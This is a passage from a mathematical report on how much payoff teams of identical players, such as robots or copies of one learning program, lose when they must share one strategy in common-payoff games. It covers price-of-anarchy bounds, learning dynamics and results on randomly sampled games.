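Finally, suppose exactly one of $n$ players must act, as when one robot has to pass through a narrow door and two would block it. If each player acts independently with probability $p$, the team succeeds with probability $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. The best choice is $p = 1/n$, which gives a success probability of $(1-1/n)^{n-1}$. This tends to $1/e$, about 0.37, as $n$ grows.

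| Players | Every job must be done | Payoff is the share of jobs done | Exactly one player must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.094 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.00036 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The players behave identically in the two job games. Ten players who choose among ten jobs at random complete about two thirds of the jobs on average, but they complete all ten less than once in 2,000 attempts. If at least one player must act and extra players do no harm, no payoff is lost, because everyone can act.

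### A floor for the best shared strategy

The job game in which every job must be done is the worst case among games whose payoff is never negative and depends only on how many players take each action. In any such game, the best symmetric profile earns at least $n!/n^n$ of the unrestricted optimum.

To see why, take an optimal plan and let $k_a$ be the number of players it assigns to action $a$. Now let every player independently choose $a$ with probability $k_a/n$, so that each action comes up as often, on average, as the plan requires. The probability that the draws produce exactly the right numbers is

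$$\frac{n!}{\prod_a k_a!}\prod_a\left(\frac{k_a}{n}\right)^{k_a} = \frac{n!}{n^n}\prod_a \frac{k_a^{k_a}}{k_a!},$$

where the products run over the actions that the plan uses. Each factor $k_a^{k_a}/k_a!$ is at least 1, because $k_a^{k_a}$ multiplies $k_a$ by itself while $k_a!$ multiplies together numbers no larger than $k_a$. So the team earns the full optimum with probability at least $n!/n^n$. In all other cases it earns at least zero, and the best shared strategy can only do better.

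This derivation was done for this report, but a known inequality about polynomials gives the same floor. The expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities when players use separate strategies, and becomes a polynomial of degree $n$ in a single set of probabilities when they all use the same one. Mathematicians call the largest possible ratio of the first function's maximum to the second's a polarization constant. *Projection constants for spaces of multivariate polynomials* (2022) gives its value as $n^n/n!$ for the space $\ell_1$, in which the size of a vector is the sum of its absolute entries. With non-negative payoffs, the two maxima are the unrestricted and the symmetric optimum.

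The floor is much higher when the optimal plan uses few actions. With two actions, an even split is the hardest plan to hit by chance. Ten players who toss fair coins split five and five with probability 0.25, and a hundred players split evenly with probability 0.08. The floor therefore falls roughly as the inverse square root of the team's size, whereas it falls exponentially when every player needs a different action.

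More payoff can be lost when some reorderings of the players change the payoffs. If the first half of ten agents must all take one action and the second half the other, only two of the 1,024 possible combinations succeed, compared with 252 if any even split will do. The floor can also fail in such games. Suppose three robots stand in a circle, and the team earns 1 only if their actions, read clockwise from the first robot, are abc, bca or cab. The robots are interchangeable because rotating them leaves the payoffs unchanged, but swapping two of them changes the payoffs. The best shared strategy succeeds with probability 1/9, half of the 2/9 that the floor would guarantee.

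The guarantee also fails when payoffs can be negative. If differing pays 1 and a clash pays −10, players who flip fair coins average −4.5, and without a safer action their best shared strategy has a payoff below zero. A version of the result still holds in every fully symmetric game, because a modeller can first subtract the lowest payoff from all the payoffs. The best shared strategy covers at least $n!/n^n$ of the distance from the lowest payoff to the optimum. For the taxis, this means at least half of the distance from 1 to 2, and they achieve exactly half.

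The same numbers apply to a single agent who forgets. A driver who must visit $n$ places in any order, and who forgets each trip as soon as it ends, has at most an $n!/n^n$ chance of visiting them all in $n$ trips. Perfect memory would raise this to 1. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) find that the gain from giving a forgetful player perfect memory has no upper limit in general, but they bound it using features of the game, such as how many times in a row the player can face a decision without being able to tell the occasions apart ($n$ for the driver).

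### Two sources of loss

The lower bound applies to the best symmetric profile, but a learning algorithm may find one that is best only among nearby symmetric profiles. Emmons and colleagues proved that such a local symmetric optimum is still a Nash equilibrium, but it can earn an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimal payoff.

Suppose two players each choose a, b or c. The team earns 0.2 if one chooses a and the other b, 1 if both choose c, and nothing otherwise. The players could share the strategy of always choosing c and lose nothing. If they instead toss a coin between a and b, they earn 0.1. This is a local symmetric optimum, because a small move towards c mostly produces mismatched choices. If both players put probability $r$ on c and divide the rest equally between a and b, the expected payoff is

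$$0.1(1-r)^2 + r^2,$$

which falls at first and exceeds 0.1 only when $r$ is above 2/11, or about 0.18. If 0.2 were replaced by a smaller positive number, the coin toss would still be a local optimum and the ratio could be as close to zero as one likes.

The team in this example falls 0.9 short of the optimum. It loses 0.1 because the players randomise independently. If they make small improvements that move their strategies apart, one settles on a and the other on b, and the payoff rises to 0.2. The remaining 0.8 is lost because the team is at the wrong equilibrium. Breaking the symmetry doesn't recover this part, since neither player gains by switching to c alone.

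The players in this game use the wrong actions, but a team can also lose payoff by using the right actions in the wrong proportions. Suppose ten players each choose between a and b, and the team earns 0.01 if exactly one chooses b, 1 if exactly nine do, and nothing otherwise. At one local symmetric optimum, each player chooses b with probability very close to one tenth, and the team earns about 0.004. If the players then stop using identical strategies, they can end up with exactly one player choosing b and a payoff of 0.01. From there, if any one player switched actions, the payoff would fall to zero.

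A team can also be at the wrong equilibrium without randomising at all. In the ten-robot game from Emmons and colleagues, the sure action a pays 1, and a split into one b and nine c's pays $1+\epsilon$. A shared strategy produces that split with probability at most $0.9^9$, or 0.387. The sure action is therefore the better shared strategy as long as

$$0.387\,(1+\epsilon) < 1,$$

which holds for $\epsilon$ up to about 1.58. So even if the coordinated outcome paid two and a half times as much as the safe one, ten identical robots without any means of telling themselves apart should still take the safe one. Their loss would be 60% of the optimum, all of it due to the restriction to one strategy and none to chance.

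Above that threshold, the best shared strategy is to randomise between b and c. Yet always choosing a remains a local symmetric optimum, however large $\epsilon$ is, because a robot that switches alone reduces the payoff to zero. If the coordinated outcome had a payoff of 100, robots that had learned to choose a would get 1% of the optimum, while robots that randomised would get about 39%.

### A small loss: two robots with private needs

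The loss can also be small, as in Emmons and colleagues' example of two robots competing for a resource. Under the robots' best shared plan, each is aggressive with probability 1/6 when its need is high and never when its need is low. The combinations of needs are equally likely, and the team's expected payoff for each is as follows.

| Needs | Both always cautious | Best shared plan | Only robot 1 is aggressive, when its need is high |
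|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Robot 1 high, robot 2 low | 5 | 5.17 | 6 |
| Robot 1 low, robot 2 high | 5 | 5.17 | 5 |
| Both high | 6 | 5.83 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 5.04 | 5.25 |

The exact averages are 121/24 (about 5.04) for the shared plan and 21/4 (5.25) for the asymmetric one. Emmons and colleagues got 4.28 for the shared plan because they valued the resource at 4 whenever both robots are cautious, although it is worth 5 on average when one need is high and 6 when both are. The asymmetric plan is still better, as they concluded, but by 0.21 instead of almost 1.

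The shared plan earns 96% of the optimum if zero means that nobody gets the resource. Measured from what the robots earn by always being cautious, it captures only one sixth of the available gain (1/24 out of 1/4). The first figure is relevant if the designer wants to know the value of the whole system, and the second if the designer wants to know the value of better coordination. Some of the inefficiency has nothing to do with symmetry, since the team could earn 5.5 if each robot knew the other's need.

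### The price of anarchy

The comparison so far has been between the optimum and one particular equilibrium. For guarantees that hold for every equilibrium of a game, computer scientists usually use the price of anarchy, the ratio between the optimal payoff and the payoff of the worst equilibrium. According to Roughgarden and Tardos, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced it in 1999 as the "coordination ratio". Some authors divide the optimum by the equilibrium, so that larger numbers are worse, and others do the reverse.

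The price of stability compares the best equilibrium with the optimum. In a common-payoff game it is always 1, because the optimal plan is an equilibrium. The price of anarchy can be as bad as possible even in very small games. If two players earn 1 when both choose X and 0 otherwise, then both choosing Y is an equilibrium with payoff 0, because neither player can raise the payoff by switching alone.

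Including randomised equilibria in the measure can change the result greatly. In an example from Roughgarden and Tardos, $m$ jobs each choose one of $m$ machines, and each job does better with fewer others on its machine. In every deterministic equilibrium, each machine gets one job, which is optimal. But it is also an equilibrium for all jobs to choose at random, and the expected number on the busiest machine then grows in proportion to $\log m/\log\log m$. The jobs don't share a common payoff in this game, but the whole loss comes from players independently making the same choice, as it does for the taxis.

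Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games*, ask how much the guarantee improves if small groups can change their actions together. They call a joint action a $k$-strong Nash equilibrium if no group of up to $k$ agents can raise the shared payoff by changing its members' actions. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when $k = 1$, and only optimal joint actions qualify when $k$ is the size of the whole team.

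Suppose a light parcel and a heavy one are equally valuable. Robot 1 can carry either, but robot 2 can carry only the light one. If robot 1 takes the light parcel and robot 2 stands idle, the team delivers one parcel, and neither robot can raise that number alone. Together they can deliver both parcels if robot 1 switches to the heavy one and robot 2 takes the light one, so the original outcome is a 1-strong equilibrium but not a 2-strong one.

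Ferguson and colleagues' general bound uses a property called smoothness. Let $W(a)$ be the payoff of a joint action $a$. Take any other joint action $a'$, choose a group of a given size at random, and let its members switch from their part of $a$ to their part of $a'$. The game is smooth with parameters $\lambda$ and $\mu$ if the average payoff after such a switch is always at least $\lambda W(a') - \mu W(a)$. Now let $a$ be a $k$-strong equilibrium and $a'$ an optimal plan, and let the groups have at most $k$ members. No group gains by switching, so

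$$W(a) \ge \lambda W(a') - \mu W(a), \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \frac{W(a)}{W(a')} \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}.$$

How good the bound is depends on the parameters one can find. Ferguson and colleagues give a linear program that computes the exact worst case for problems in which agents choose among resources and each resource's contribution depends on how many agents use it. In the four kinds of resource problem they plot, the guarantee rises as larger groups collaborate.

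Without such structure, even very large groups may be unable to raise the payoff. Suppose a team earns 1 if everyone adopts a new standard, 0.01 if everyone keeps the old one, and nothing if they are divided. If everyone keeps the old standard, no group smaller than the whole team can raise the payoff by switching. The same is true when every player flips a fair coin in the game that rewards the team if an odd number of players choose "1".

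*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a team faces an adversary, its worst Nash equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse for the team than its best, even with two teammates, two actions each and payoffs of 0 or 1. The paper also compares the payoff a team can get by correlating its actions with the payoff it can get by drawing them independently. With $n$ players, including the adversary, and $m$ actions each, the largest possible ratio of the first to the second is $m^{n-2}$.

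### Searching for one prize

In *The Shared Discovery Paradox*, Nakajima (2026) derives an exact price of anarchy for a search problem. One of several boxes contains a prize, and $N$ searchers each open one box. They agree on how likely each box is to hold the prize, and those who open the right box split the prize equally. The searchers' payoffs therefore add up to the probability that somebody finds the prize. But this is not a common-payoff game, because each searcher would rather find the prize alone than with others.

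The best plan is to open the $N$ most likely boxes. Nakajima proves that its chance of success is at most $2 - 1/N$ times that of any equilibrium, randomised or not, and credits the bound to earlier work by Gairing. The proof assigns each searcher one box from the best plan and considers a move to it. If nobody else has chosen the box, the searcher gets its full value. If others have chosen it, the searcher gets at least a share of $1/N$, and the group already covers that box. Since no searcher gains by moving at an equilibrium, adding up these comparisons gives the bound. The bound is 1.875 for eight searchers, so an equilibrium achieves at least 53% of the best possible chance.

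In Nakajima's worst case, nobody randomises. One box holds the prize with probability 1/2, and $N$ others hold it with probability $1/(2N)$ each. All $N$ searchers open the likely box. Each expects to receive $1/(2N)$, the same as from opening another box, so none gains by switching. They find the prize with probability 1/2, whereas a coordinated search would find it with probability $1 - 1/(2N)$.

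This worst case depends on dividing the prize. If all searchers received the same payoff whenever anyone succeeded, a searcher who left the crowded box would raise that payoff by $1/(2N)$. The incentives would then match those under another rule that Nakajima studies, which pays the prize only to a searcher who finds it alone, because under either rule a move changes the searcher's own payoff by as much as it changes the group's chance of success. Nakajima proves that every deterministic equilibrium under the sole-finder rule is optimal, provided there are at least as many boxes as searchers and each box might hold the prize. Under these conditions, a team with a common payoff can therefore have an equilibrium below the optimum only if some members randomise.

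That loss is limited if the team uses its best shared strategy. If each of the $N$ searchers chooses at random among the $N$ most likely boxes, each of these boxes is opened with probability $1-(1-1/N)^N$, so the team achieves at least 63% of the best possible chance, whatever the probabilities of the boxes. This is far better than $n!/n^n$, because when two searchers open the same box, they waste one attempt but the other attempts still count. When $N$ boxes are equally likely, Nakajima's equilibrium has this form, and eight searchers achieve 66% of the optimum.

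In Nakajima's main example, eight searchers face sixteen boxes, and each receives an independent clue that points to the right box with probability 0.2. Their chance of success depends on how they use the clues.

| What the searchers do | Chance of finding the prize | Expected number of different boxes opened |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the clues and all open the most likely box | 0.383 | 1 |
| Pool the clues and play the symmetric equilibrium with a divided prize | 0.599 | 2.67 |
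| Each follow their own clue | 0.832 | 6.16 |
| Pool the clues and let a coordinator assign the eight most likely boxes | 0.859 | 8 |

Searchers who pool their clues have better information, but nothing distinguishes them from one another. Searchers who keep their clues private act differently because they have seen different clues, and they do almost as well as the coordinated team. Even eight searchers who ignored the clues and agreed to open different boxes would succeed half the time, more often than searchers who all follow the best pooled guess.

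The advantage of private clues depends on the clues being independent. Nakajima also considers searchers who each copy a common source with some probability instead of receiving a clue of their own. When that probability is 0.95, following one's own clue succeeds 26% of the time, compared with 38% for the equilibrium with pooled clues and 60% for the coordinated plan.

A price of anarchy doesn't measure how likely players are to reach the worst equilibrium. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) study congestion games, in which each player's cost depends on how many others use the same resources. They prove that the deterministic equilibria that make the standard bounds tight are saddle points, which natural learning rules avoid from almost every starting point. They also show that the usual bound of 5/2 for costs that rise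 linearly depends on no coefficient being negative. If coefficients may be negative as long as the costs themselves stay positive, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even with two players who have two strategies each. The shifts in cost that raise it don't change how the players learn.

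## Mathematical models of which equilibrium learners reach

Theorists model learning as a rule for adjusting strategies, then work out which equilibria players reach from many starting points. In common-payoff games, the equilibrium they reach depends mainly on whether the players adjust one shared strategy or separate ones, and on how noisy their choices are.

### The same rule with one strategy or two

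Under a rule called multiplicative weights, each player keeps a weight for every action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, the player multiplies each weight by a factor that increases with the action's payoff, such as $1 + \varepsilon u$, where $\varepsilon$ is the step size. As the steps become very small, this rule turns into the replicator dynamics,

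$$\frac{dp_a}{dt} = p_a\,(u_a - \bar u),$$

where $p_a$ is the probability of action $a$, $u_a$ is its expected payoff against what the other players currently do, and $\bar u$ is the player's average payoff.

In the XOR game, where two players earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match, let the players take the first action with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Against the second player, the first action earns $1-q$ and the second action earns $q$. The two players therefore learn according to

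$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(1-2q), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = q(1-q)(1-2p).$$

If both players come from one population, $q$ always equals $p$, and only one equation remains:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(1-2p).$$

This is positive when $p$ is below one half and negative when $p$ is above it. A population that starts at $p = 0.9$ earns 0.18, then moves to the fair coin, $p = 0.5$, where it earns 0.5 and stays.

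For two separate learners near the fair coins, with $p = 1/2 + x$ and $q = 1/2 + y$, the equations become $dx/dt \approx -y/2$ and $dy/dt \approx -x/2$. The sum $x + y$ shrinks like $e^{-t/2}$, while the difference $x - y$ grows like $e^{t/2}$. The players therefore correct any shared deviation from $1/2$ but amplify any difference between them.

For example, if they start at 0.9 and 0.8, both take the first action too often and begin to reduce it, the second player faster than the first. When the second player reaches one half, the first has only come down to about 0.83. From then on, the first player moves back towards 1 while the second continues to 0, and they end up with the full payoff.

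In this game the ratio $p(1-p)/[q(1-q)]$ never changes as the players learn. It equals 1 at the equilibrium where both players toss fair coins ($p = q = 1/2$), so a pair can reach that equilibrium only if the ratio starts at 1, which requires $q = p$ or $q = 1-p$. Pairs with $q = 1-p$ move away from the equilibrium, so only pairs that start with exactly $q = p$ reach it.

The replicator dynamics never lower the team's payoff, whether the players have separate strategies or share one. With separate strategies, the payoff rises at a rate equal to the variance of each player's action payoffs, summed over the players. The same formula holds for a fully interchangeable team that shares one strategy. Learners that share a strategy stop at one half because they cannot adopt different strategies.

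### Congestion games

Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009), in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, extended this kind of analysis to congestion games, a large class of games in which each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route. The cost of a resource depends on how many players use it, and a player's cost is the total cost of the resources it chose.

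These players can have conflicting interests, but congestion games belong to the potential games described earlier, which have the same best replies as common-payoff games. The potential of an outcome is

$$\Phi = \sum_e \sum_{j=1}^{\ell_e} c_e(j),$$

where $\ell_e$ is the number of players on resource $e$ and $c_e(j)$ is its cost when $j$ players use it. The matching common payoff is $-\Phi$. The link also runs the other way, because a common payoff is itself a potential, and every finite game with a potential can be rewritten as a congestion game.

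Kleinberg and colleagues show that players who use multiplicative weights with small enough steps approach a set of equilibria called weakly stable (in a different sense from Milchtaich's). An equilibrium is weakly stable if, when any one randomising player is fixed on an action it sometimes uses, every other randomising player remains indifferent between the actions it randomises over. The equilibrium in XOR where both players flip fair coins is not weakly stable, because when one player is fixed on the first action, the other strictly prefers the second.

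Every deterministic equilibrium passes the test, because no player randomises. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the costs of the resources are independent random draws, only the deterministic equilibria pass, with probability 1. So in almost all congestion games, learners stop randomising. This holds even if the players use different step sizes, as long as all of them are small.

A few randomised equilibria do pass this test. In one, four players each flip a fair coin to choose, and they earn 1 if an odd number of them choose "1". Fixing any one player's choice leaves the rest indifferent. Separate replicator learners still almost never end there. As in XOR, the ratio of $p_i(1-p_i)$ between any two players stays constant, so two players who start at different distances from one half can't both arrive at one half. From almost every start, the team reaches the full payoff of 1.

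### Average performance

Deterministic equilibria can still be inefficient, and how often learners stop at a poor one depends on where they start. In *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) measure this by weighting each equilibrium by the volume of its region of attraction, the set of starting points from which the replicator dynamics lead to it. They draw the starting strategies uniformly at random to represent ignorance of what players initially believe.

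This average makes sense only if each path settles at a single point. They prove that each path does in congestion games whose costs rise linearly with use, and in networks where each linked pair of players shares a payoff. They also prove that the set of starting points that lead to unstable equilibria has zero volume, even when a game has a continuum of such equilibria.

In XOR, the two efficient outcomes each attract half of all starting points, so the average payoff is 1, although the price of anarchy includes an equilibrium that earns 0.5. Similarly, when $n$ jobs choose among $n$ identical machines, the inefficient equilibrium of uniform random choice has no weight in the average, and Panageas and Piliouras find that learners achieve the optimal load on average.

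They get a less favourable result when players have to match. Suppose two players earn 1 if both choose the first action, 2 if both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. If each chooses the first action with probability 2/3, they are at an equilibrium that earns 2/3, but it attracts a region of zero volume. The better deterministic equilibrium attracts a share of

$$\frac{9 + 2\sqrt{3}\,\pi}{27} \approx 0.736$$

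of the starting points and the worse one attracts the remaining 0.264. The average payoff is therefore about 1.74, or 87% of the optimum.

If the better outcome pays $w$ instead of 2, the worse one earns only $1/w$ of the optimum, a share that approaches zero as $w$ grows. But the worse outcome's region of attraction also shrinks, and the average never falls below about 83% of the optimum. When one central player plays this game with any number of others, Panageas and Piliouras's bound guarantees an average of at least about 70%.

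These figures depend heavily on the uniform draw. A set of zero volume is negligible if each player's starting point is drawn independently, but copies of one program with the same initial settings always start inside such a set. In XOR, learners reach the fair coins from exactly this set, so a developer can't use the average of 1 to predict the payoff of a team of copies.

### Large steps

The replicator dynamics assume infinitesimal steps. With finite steps, two players can each respond sensibly to the other's last strategy and still make matters worse, because both leave a crowded option at once and crowd the alternative. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, found that whether this happens can depend on a detail of the update rule that most writers ignore.

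The learning rule has two versions. In the linear version, a player multiplies the probability of each action by $1 - \varepsilon C$, where $C$ is the action's expected cost, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The exponential version uses the factor $(1-\varepsilon)^C$ instead. The two factors are nearly equal when $\varepsilon$ is small.

Their simplest example has two players who each choose one of two bins. Each player's cost is 1 if they share a bin and 1/2 if they don't, so this is XOR with a different scale. The players start with the same probability $x$ of choosing the first bin and use the very large step size $\varepsilon = 1 - e^{-10}$. Under the exponential rule, each round changes the log-odds of the first bin by $5(1-2x)$, which overshoots $x = 1/2$. From almost every common starting point, the players end up in a cycle of length two.

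In that cycle, the probabilities alternate between about 0.145 and 0.855 from round to round. The players then choose different bins only 25% of the time, half as often as with fair coins. Under the linear rule with the same $\varepsilon$, they converge to an equilibrium, but because they started out identical, they reach the fair coin rather than the efficient split.

When the second bin costs 1.4 times as much as the first, the exponential rule can produce chaos. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that cycles of every length exist, and that from uncountably many starting points the players never settle into any cycle. They also show that for any step size, however small, this happens in some game with enough players or a suitable cost structure.

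Under the linear rule, the expected potential provably falls in every round until the players reach a fixed point, as long as all the factors $1 - \varepsilon C$ stay positive. This holds even if only some players update in a given round. If the fixed points are isolated and every action starts with a positive probability, the players converge to a Nash equilibrium.

All the examples of cycles and chaos start with identical players, and Palaiopanos and colleagues leave open whether typical starting points can also produce them. In the game with two equal bins, a small difference between the players ends the cycle. If the players have probabilities $p$ and $q$, the gap between their log-odds increases by $10(p-q)$ each round. Near the cycle, this more than doubles a tiny gap every round, so the players soon separate.

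### Which randomised equilibria learners can reach

Learners sometimes reach randomised equilibria. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Several simple learning rules approach the equilibrium of this game, where both players choose at random. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, identify how such cases differ from XOR.

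They study players who make smoothed best replies. Player $n$ has payoff $f_n$ and considers the strategy that maximises

$$f_n(x_n, x_{-n}) - \beta\,h_n(x_n),$$

where $h_n$ is a convex penalty that keeps the player from committing fully to one action, and $\beta$ sets the amount of smoothing. In each round the player moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way from its current strategy to this reply. The point where everyone's strategy equals their own smoothed reply is a smoothed equilibrium, which approximates a Nash equilibrium more closely as $\beta$ gets smaller.

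Whether players return to such a point depends on an interaction matrix $J$. Its block for players $n$ and $m$ contains the second derivatives of $f_n$ with respect to both their strategies, and so measures how a change by $m$ alters $n$'s incentives. The blocks on the diagonal are zero because a player's payoff is linear in its own strategy. If $H$ is the block-diagonal matrix of second derivatives of the penalties, a small disturbance along an eigenvector of $H^{-1}J$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ gets multiplied in each round by

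$$1 - \eta + \frac{\eta\lambda}{\beta}.$$

The eigenvalues of $H^{-1}J$ sum to zero, so either all of them have zero real part or at least one has a positive real part. In the second case, the multiplier has absolute value greater than 1 once $\beta$ is small enough, for every step size $\eta$, so the disturbance grows.

So and Ma call an equilibrium uniformly stable if all the eigenvalues are purely imaginary for every $H$. The condition covers every $H$ because different penalties correspond to different ways of improving one's payoff, and a player doesn't know which one the others use. In matching pennies, what encourages one player discourages the other, so the eigenvalues are imaginary, and players without smoothing circle the equilibrium instead of leaving it.

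This stability condition turns out to be closely related to whether the players could all do better. So and Ma first remove from each player's payoff whatever that player's own choice doesn't affect, since it has no influence on learning. They call an equilibrium strategically Pareto optimal if no other profile makes every player strictly better off in what remains. For equilibria in which every player uses all its actions, they prove two implications:

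- If an equilibrium and all profiles near it are uniformly stable, it is strategically Pareto optimal.
- If an equilibrium is strategically Pareto optimal, it is itself uniformly stable.

Both require that influence between players runs in both directions and that chains of influence connect all of them. When payoffs come only from pairwise interactions, the two conditions are equivalent.

The convergence theorem applies when the whole neighbourhood is uniformly stable. The players then reach the smoothed equilibrium from any starting point, for every choice of penalty, provided $\eta$ is at most a constant times $\beta^2$. Greater precision requires smaller steps. The error falls with the inverse square root of the number of rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rounds. A version of the theorem covers players who leave some actions unused, provided those actions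 are strictly worse, but it guarantees convergence only from nearby starting points.

If the equilibrium isn't uniformly stable, So and Ma prove that, for at least one set of penalties, the smoothed equilibria near it become unstable at small $\beta$. They conjecture that this is true of almost all penalties. They leave open whether players who move away from such an equilibrium do so in a way that benefits everyone.

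The link with collective rationality is limited to randomised equilibria, since learners still settle on mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

### The common-payoff case

The result is stronger when all players share one payoff $u$, because $J$ is then the symmetric matrix of second derivatives of $u$ from the argument about small joint deviations. The matrix $H^{-1}J$ has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix $H^{-1/2}JH^{-1/2}$, so its eigenvalues are real. They add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless $J$ is zero.

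This holds for every $H$. Therefore, in a common-payoff game, a fully mixed equilibrium with a non-zero $J$ is unstable under every penalty once $\beta$ is small enough, which is a stronger result than So and Ma's conjecture would give. Their convergence theorem would apply only if $J$ were zero throughout a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which happens only if the payoff is the same whatever the players do.

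The positive eigenvalue belongs to the saddle described earlier. The formula also shows how much smoothing is needed to keep players there. With small steps, players return after a small disturbance if $\beta$ is above the largest eigenvalue of $H^{-1}J$ and leave if it is below.

### How noise keeps players at the coin flip

A common form of smoothing rewards players for being unpredictable. Each player receives the expected payoff plus $T$ times the entropy of its own strategy, $-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is highest for a fair coin. $T$ then plays the role of $\beta$. In XOR with payoffs 1 and 0, the first player's smoothed reply is

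$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1-2q)/T}}.$$

Suppose the players shift away from the fair coins by $x$ in opposite directions. The expected payoff rises by $2x^2$, but each player's entropy falls by about $2x^2$, which reduces their combined entropy bonus by about $4Tx^2$. The loss exceeds the gain when $T$ is above one half. The matrix calculation gives the same threshold, since $J$ has off-diagonal entries of −2 and the entropy penalty has a second derivative of 4 at the fair coin, so the largest eigenvalue is $2/4 = 1/2$.

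Separate learners therefore stay at the coin flip above one half, as shared learners do. Below one half they move apart, but the bonus still keeps them from committing fully.

| Entropy weight $T$ | Probabilities of the first action where separate learners settle | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.49 | 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 and 0.14 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.96 |
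| 0.1 | nearly 1 and nearly 0 | nearly 1 |

The threshold is proportional to the payoff at stake. If the payoff for success were 10 instead of 1, the threshold would be 5. Adding a constant to all payoffs does not change it, so the taxi game also has a threshold of one half.

Larger teams can be far more sensitive. If $n$ players have to cover $n$ jobs and earn 1 only when every job gets done, the same calculation gives a threshold of

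$$\frac{(n-2)!}{n^{\,n-1}}.$$

The threshold is 1/2 for two players, 1/9 for three and about 0.00004 for ten. A bonus with $T = 0.01$ would barely affect two players, but ten players choosing jobs at random would return to that behaviour after any small disturbance. If the payoff is the share of jobs done, the threshold for ten players is about 0.004, because the payoff rises when even one pair stops choosing the same job.

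In the odd-number game with four players, where $J$ is zero at the fair coins, any positive $T$ makes this equilibrium stable against small disturbances. With $T = 0.01$, if each player's probability shifts by less than about 0.07, the players return to fair coins, even if their combined shifts would raise the payoff.

### Deep networks, partial observation and limited time

In all these models, a player can adjust its probabilities in one situation without affecting any other, and it knows the expected payoff of every action. When a deep network controls an agent, however, the same parameters determine its behaviour in many situations, so an update that separates two agents in one situation may undo their coordination in another. The agent also usually observes only the payoff of the action it took, which adds noise to its updates. This noise can push separate agents off a saddle, while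 an entropy bonus pulls them back.

The instability argument can fail under partial observation. When an agent acts several times without being able to tell the occasions apart, like the forgetful driver, its payoff can be nonlinear in its own probabilities, so the diagonal blocks of $J$ need not be zero. The eigenvalues then need not sum to zero, and randomising can be stable even for separate learners.

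Most of the theorems also describe long-run behaviour, but training stops after a finite time. Under the replicator dynamics without smoothing, two XOR players who start 0.01 from the fair coin in opposite directions take about 8 units of time before each plays one action with probability 0.9. If they start ten times closer, they take only about 5 units more. Four players in the odd-number game who start 0.01 from the coin, in a combination that raises the payoff, take about 2,500 units to reach the same probability, and about 250,000 if they start ten times closer.

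## Sampled games: how common the problem is and how hard the optimum is to find

Emmons and colleagues estimated how often a team's best shared strategy involves randomising, which hand-built examples like the taxi game can't show. They generated common-payoff games at random and searched each one for its symmetric optimum. The best strategy they found was randomised in a little under half of the games with unrelated payoffs, and in none of the games that rewarded players for matching.

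### The games and the results

The games came from GAMUT, a suite of game generators for testing algorithms. In its RandomGame class, the payoff of each outcome is drawn independently between −100 and 100. The players are interchangeable, so an outcome is a count of how many players chose each action. In a CoordinationGame, the payoff is between 0 and 100 when everyone chooses the same action and between −100 and 0 otherwise. In a third class, CollaborationGame, the payoff is exactly 100 when everyone chooses the same action and lower otherwise. Emmons and colleagues left out the CollaborationGame results because they were nearly identical to those for CoordinationGame.

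They varied the numbers of players and actions from two to five and drew 100 games for each of the sixteen combinations. In each game they made twenty attempts to find the optimum from random starting points, ten with the replicator dynamics and ten with sequential least squares programming, a standard method that improves a solution step by step within constraints. They used the best of the twenty results in place of the true optimum, which is NP-hard (defined below) to compute.

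The best shared strategy was randomised in the following share of random games.

| Players | 2 actions | 3 actions | 4 actions | 5 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 44% | 44% | 50% |
| 3 | 38% | 49% | 59% | 60% |
| 4 | 42% | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| 5 | 45% | 48% | 49% | 47% |

With 100 games per cell, the sampling error is about five percentage points, so many of the differences between cells could be due to chance. Exact ties have probability zero in these games, so the theorem on joint deviations applies. Several players could therefore improve on any randomised optimum by together making small changes in different directions.

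The smallest case, with two players and two actions, is easy to check by hand. It has three payoffs, one for each action the players can match on and one for choosing differently. If choosing differently gives the highest payoff, the best shared strategy is randomised. Otherwise, both players can choose the action with the higher matching payoff. The three payoffs are equally likely to be the highest, so the exact chance that the best shared strategy is randomised is one third, and the sampled 36% is well within sampling error of that.

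A similar argument gives a minimum for the larger games. With $m$ actions, take the one that pays most when everyone chooses it. If the payoff would rise when one player switched to something else, this profile is not an equilibrium. It therefore can't be the symmetric optimum, and the best shared strategy has to randomise. The comparison involves $m$ payoffs for unanimous choices and $m-1$ for single switches, and each is equally likely to be the highest. The chance that a switch pays most is

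$$\frac{m-1}{2m-1},$$

which is 33%, 40%, 43% and 44% for two to five actions. Every figure in the table is above its minimum. The minimum doesn't depend on the number of players or the range of payoffs, but it does require independent draws from a single continuous distribution.

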